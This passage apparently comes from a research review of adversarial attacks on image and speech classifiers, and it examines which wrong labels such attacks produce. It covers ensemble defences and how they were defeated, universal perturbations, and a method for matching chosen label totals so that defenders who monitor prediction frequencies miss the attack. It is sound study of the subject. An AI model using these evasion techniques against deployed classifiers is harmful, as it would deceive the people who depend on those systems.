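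Abbasi and Gagné built a defence on the tendency of attacks to push each class into a few particular wrong classes. For each of the ten classes, they listed its most common wrong labels until the list covered 80% of its errors under attack. They trained one specialist network on the classes in that list and another on the remaining classes, which made 20 specialists, and added a generalist trained on all ten. Each class was therefore included in the training of 11 networks. If all 11 networks trained on "dog" vote for it, the system answers "dog" with high confidence. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21 networks, which lowers the confidence, and it can reject the image. Adversarial images made by attacking a separate ordinary network mostly got low confidence, but so did some clean CIFAR-10 images.

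He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated the system on MNIST. They summed the Carlini-Wagner penalty over every network that could output the target class, so that a single change had to work on all of them. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, and all the relevant networks gave the same wrong digit. The average L2 change was 2.50, 81% larger than the change needed for a single network. They left out CIFAR-10 because the published design was too inaccurate there even on clean images.

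Their result also bears on which classes are close. They chose the targets at random, and in 33 cases the target was one of the common wrong labels for that digit. Those 33 images needed an average change of 1.86. The others must have needed about 2.8 on average, if nearly all of the 100 sampled images were included in the overall average. So the labels that FGSM produces most often were also easier for a different attack to reach, even against a defence designed around those labels.

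None of this shows that the adversarial matrix resembles the clean one, because their large entries can be in different places. Li and colleagues' least-likely-class attack aims each scene at the class ranked last in the clean prediction, and the original label could still be recovered from the wrong one 6% of the time, more than 20 times the rate for a random guess. With randomly chosen targets, recovery dropped to the level of guessing. An attack can therefore strongly favor particular wrong labels even when they are the opposite of the model's ordinary mistakes.

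Li and colleagues drew how a small MNIST network labels each true digit, and how those labels change under attack, but did not calculate how similar the two mappings are. The network misclassified about 1,600 of the 60,000 training images, roughly 18 for each pair of true digit and wrong label, so they could have computed a rank correlation for each digit.

### Seventeen robust networks

Adversarial training moves class boundaries, and Paiton and colleagues found that in one network it increased the variety of classes near most images. But Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found that errors were concentrated in a few classes in networks trained to resist attacks. They attacked 19 such networks for CIFAR-10, using APGD with a budget of 8 levels. Two of the networks had almost no robustness, so the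 counts cover the other 17.

Under attack, all 17 networks misclassified 2,471 of the 10,000 test images, and all 17 classified another 3,319 correctly. Some of the 2,471 may be images that the networks get wrong even without an attack. The networks averaged about 56% accuracy under this attack, so if their failures had been independent, we would expect fewer than one image in either group. Most of the images that every network misclassified were birds, cats, deer and dogs, while the networks mostly classified planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks correctly.

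The average confusion matrix for successful attacks has a few large entries and is largely symmetric. About as many cats are misclassified as dogs as the reverse, and the same holds for cars and trucks. Other pairs, such as planes and ships, deer and frogs, and deer and birds, have similar backgrounds rather than similar subjects. If attacks mostly cross the nearest boundary, we would expect symmetry because two neighbouring classes share that boundary. But a shared boundary doesn't guarantee symmetry, since more images would cross from the class whose images lie closer to it. Schwinn and colleagues did not compare the matrix with one for clean images, and an average over many networks can hide differences between them.

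They also argued that attacks are weaker because they push inputs toward too few classes. Their replacement loss, called Jitter, divides the logits by the largest absolute value among them and multiplies by 10 before softmax. It then measures the Euclidean distance between the resulting probabilities and the correct answer, with random noise added to the probabilities at every step to vary the direction of the search. On one network, they recorded which labels each class received at least once, and Jitter produced many more pairs of true class and assigned label than the attack's standard loss.

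Jitter lowered the accuracy of all 19 networks more than any of the three other losses did. The median gain over the best of the three was only about half a percentage point, although it reached 13.8 points on one network. When the parts of Jitter were added one at a time on that network, rescaling the logits cut accuracy from 52.3% to 18.3%, the new distance measure had almost no effect, and the noise cut it to 7.5%. Most of the gain there therefore came from fixing the scale of the logits, a problem that has little to do with which wrong class the attack moves toward. The noise did help, which is consistent with untargeted attacks sometimes moving toward a class they can't reach, as in the earlier example of a gradient attack that gets stuck on the way to dog while frog is within its budget.

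### One change for every image

The attacks described so far tailor the change to each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a network when added to almost any image, and it produces very different wrong labels. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which introduced the idea, drew an arrow from each ImageNet class to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The arrows converged on a handful of dominant labels, although the attack was not designed to target them. The paper hypothesizes that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

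*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) offers an explanation based on features. Its attack, which uses no labels, searches for a single pattern that changes no colour value by more than 10 levels and turns each image's penultimate-layer feature vector as far as possible from its clean direction. The attack changed between 91.5% and 98.5% of the predictions of six convolutional networks on ImageNet, and the attacked features gathered around a single new direction.

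A pattern that shifts every image's features by about the same vector v would produce a dominant label, because it adds about wₖ · v to the logit of each class k, whatever the image shows. Suppose the cat image has logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for frog, and the shift adds 0, 1 and 8 to them. The label becomes frog, with 9 against 6 for cat and 5 for dog. The same shift also adds 8 to the frog logit of a truck image. If the shift is large enough, almost every image gets the label of the class whose weights best match the shift's direction, regardless of which class was the runner-up on the clean image.

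Warnecke and Rieck found the same concentration with an even simpler attack in *Almost for Free* (May 2026). The attack passes a small filter over the image, like those photo software uses to sharpen edges, and adds the result to the image. They tuned a filter of 5 by 5 values per colour channel on 1,000 images and tested it on 5,000 others with a ResNet-50.

With a typical change of about 8 levels per colour value, 39.1% of the successful attacks produced the label "window screen", and the next most common label made up 1.6%. An even spread over ImageNet's classes would give each about 0.1%. With changes about three times as large, "swing" made up 20.1% and "mountain bike" 10.4%, and none of the top five labels was the same as before. If attacks moved each image to the network's second choice, "window screen" would have to be the second choice for more than a third of these photographs,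 which is hard to believe when they come from 1,000 classes. Other common labels at the lower strength were "spider web", "harp" and "shopping basket", all things with fine repeated lines. The filter may add a texture that the network associates with mesh.

Universal attacks preserve some of the class structure. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), a smaller follow-up to the almost identically titled *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used photographs from the VOC2012 dataset. It drew the flow of labels as a network, using a layout program that pulled strongly connected labels together. Dominant labels appeared again, but labels from the same category, such as cat and dog, also ended up side by side. Warnecke and Rieck's examples likewise include one dog breed turning into another, along with changes that make no sense.

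### Labels to order

An attacker who can target a specific class can also control how often each wrong label appears. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, did this to a network that recognises spoken commands. They wanted to make the attack harder to detect, because ordinary attacks change how often the network predicts each class, and a defender who monitors those frequencies could notice.

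Vadillo and colleagues attack a network so that the labels it gives a set of recordings add up to chosen totals. For each recording, the method runs a targeted attack on every class and keeps the classes it can reach within the limit on distortion. It then picks one of these at random, using a table of probabilities for moving from each true class to each label. The method uses linear programming to find a table that gives the chosen totals while leaving as few recordings as possible with their correct label. For example, if "yes", "no" and "stop" are equally common, turning every "yes" into "no", every "no" into "stop" and every "stop" into "yes" makes every answer wrong without changing the totals. Vadillo and colleagues report that they could closely match any set of totals while still fooling the network most of the time.

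Some classes are much harder to target successfully than others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested universal perturbations aimed at chosen CIFAR-100 classes on seven networks. The average success rate was 93.6% for "bicycle" and 40.5% for "road". According to the paper, the harder classes depend on colour or other coarse features, which are difficult to imitate with a small perturbation.

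The wrong label depends on the attack's goal as well as on the model. The prediction that it will be the runner-up class applies to untargeted attacks that fit the change to each image and stop soon after the label flips. It is of little use for attacks that apply the same change to every image or choose the wrong labels in advance.

### Do different networks make the same mistake?

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that when two MNIST models both misclassified an attacked digit, they usually gave it the same wrong label. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues cite earlier work and treat this agreement as a general property of FGSM examples in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020). They use one network's table of wrong labels to design specialists for a whole ensemble.

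Schwinn and colleagues attacked each of their networks separately and show some CIFAR-10 images that every network then assigned to the same wrong class. The networks classified a ship that appears to be in the air as a plane, a golf cart and an ambulance (both labelled "car" in the dataset) as trucks, and some cats as dogs. A person might hesitate over these pictures too. Schwinn and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,471 images had the same wrong label on every network, which would show how common this agreement is for these models.

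Whether two networks agree on a wrong class seems to depend on which class the attack produces. Ozbulak and colleagues note that when an attack aims at a random ImageNet class, a second network that is fooled rarely gives that class and typically gives one of its own top five instead. So networks may agree on wrong labels mainly because they rank the likely classes for a clean image similarly. One could test this by checking whether two networks with different second-ranked classes for an image also give it different labels after an attack.

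The wrong classes that attacks produce may differ more between networks of different designs. The perturbations aimed at "road" succeeded on 14.6% of images for a ResNet and 93.1% for a vision transformer, so a label that is hard to produce on one network can be easy on another. Ye and colleagues' universal patterns also transferred less well between designs. Those made on one convolutional network fooled other convolutional networks 39% to 96% of the time, but fooled vision transformers at most 32% of the time.

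### Does calling one breed another count?

An attack usually counts as a success if the label was right before it and wrong after it, even if the two classes are closely related. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether such a success deserves the same weight as a misread road sign. If only labels outside the canine family counted, the number of successes against canines would fall from 53,294 to 8,205. If attacks on living things and artifacts had to move the label out of those broad categories, only about one in ten of their successes would remain.

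Some of the labels that attacks produce may correctly describe something in the image. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), crowdworkers saw adversarial images with the labels networks had given them, and agreed with 22% of the labels. Many ImageNet photographs contain more than one thing, and an attack can shift the network's label from one to another. In one example, the label changed from jeep to ambulance, and a red cross in the picture supported the new label. Seeing the labels may have made the workers more willing to accept them, so 22% could be too high.

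As early as 2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* addressed this problem by introducing the least-likely-class attack, which aims for more interesting mistakes, such as labeling a dog an airplane. Because attacks can aim for such distant classes, the one-in-ten figure is not reassuring. An untargeted attack stops at the first wrong label, which for a canine is usually another of the 130 kinds of canine, so the figure is little indication of how much more the image would have to change to reach "airplane".

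Mistaking one breed for another would matter in an app that identifies breeds, but hardly at all in a car that has to avoid animals. Reporting one success rate for any wrong label and another for labels outside the category would let readers use the rate that suits their application. Measuring the second rate requires a separate attack, with a loss that doesn't reward changing the label to another breed. Otherwise, a network could look safe from serious errors only because the attack wasn't designed to cause them.
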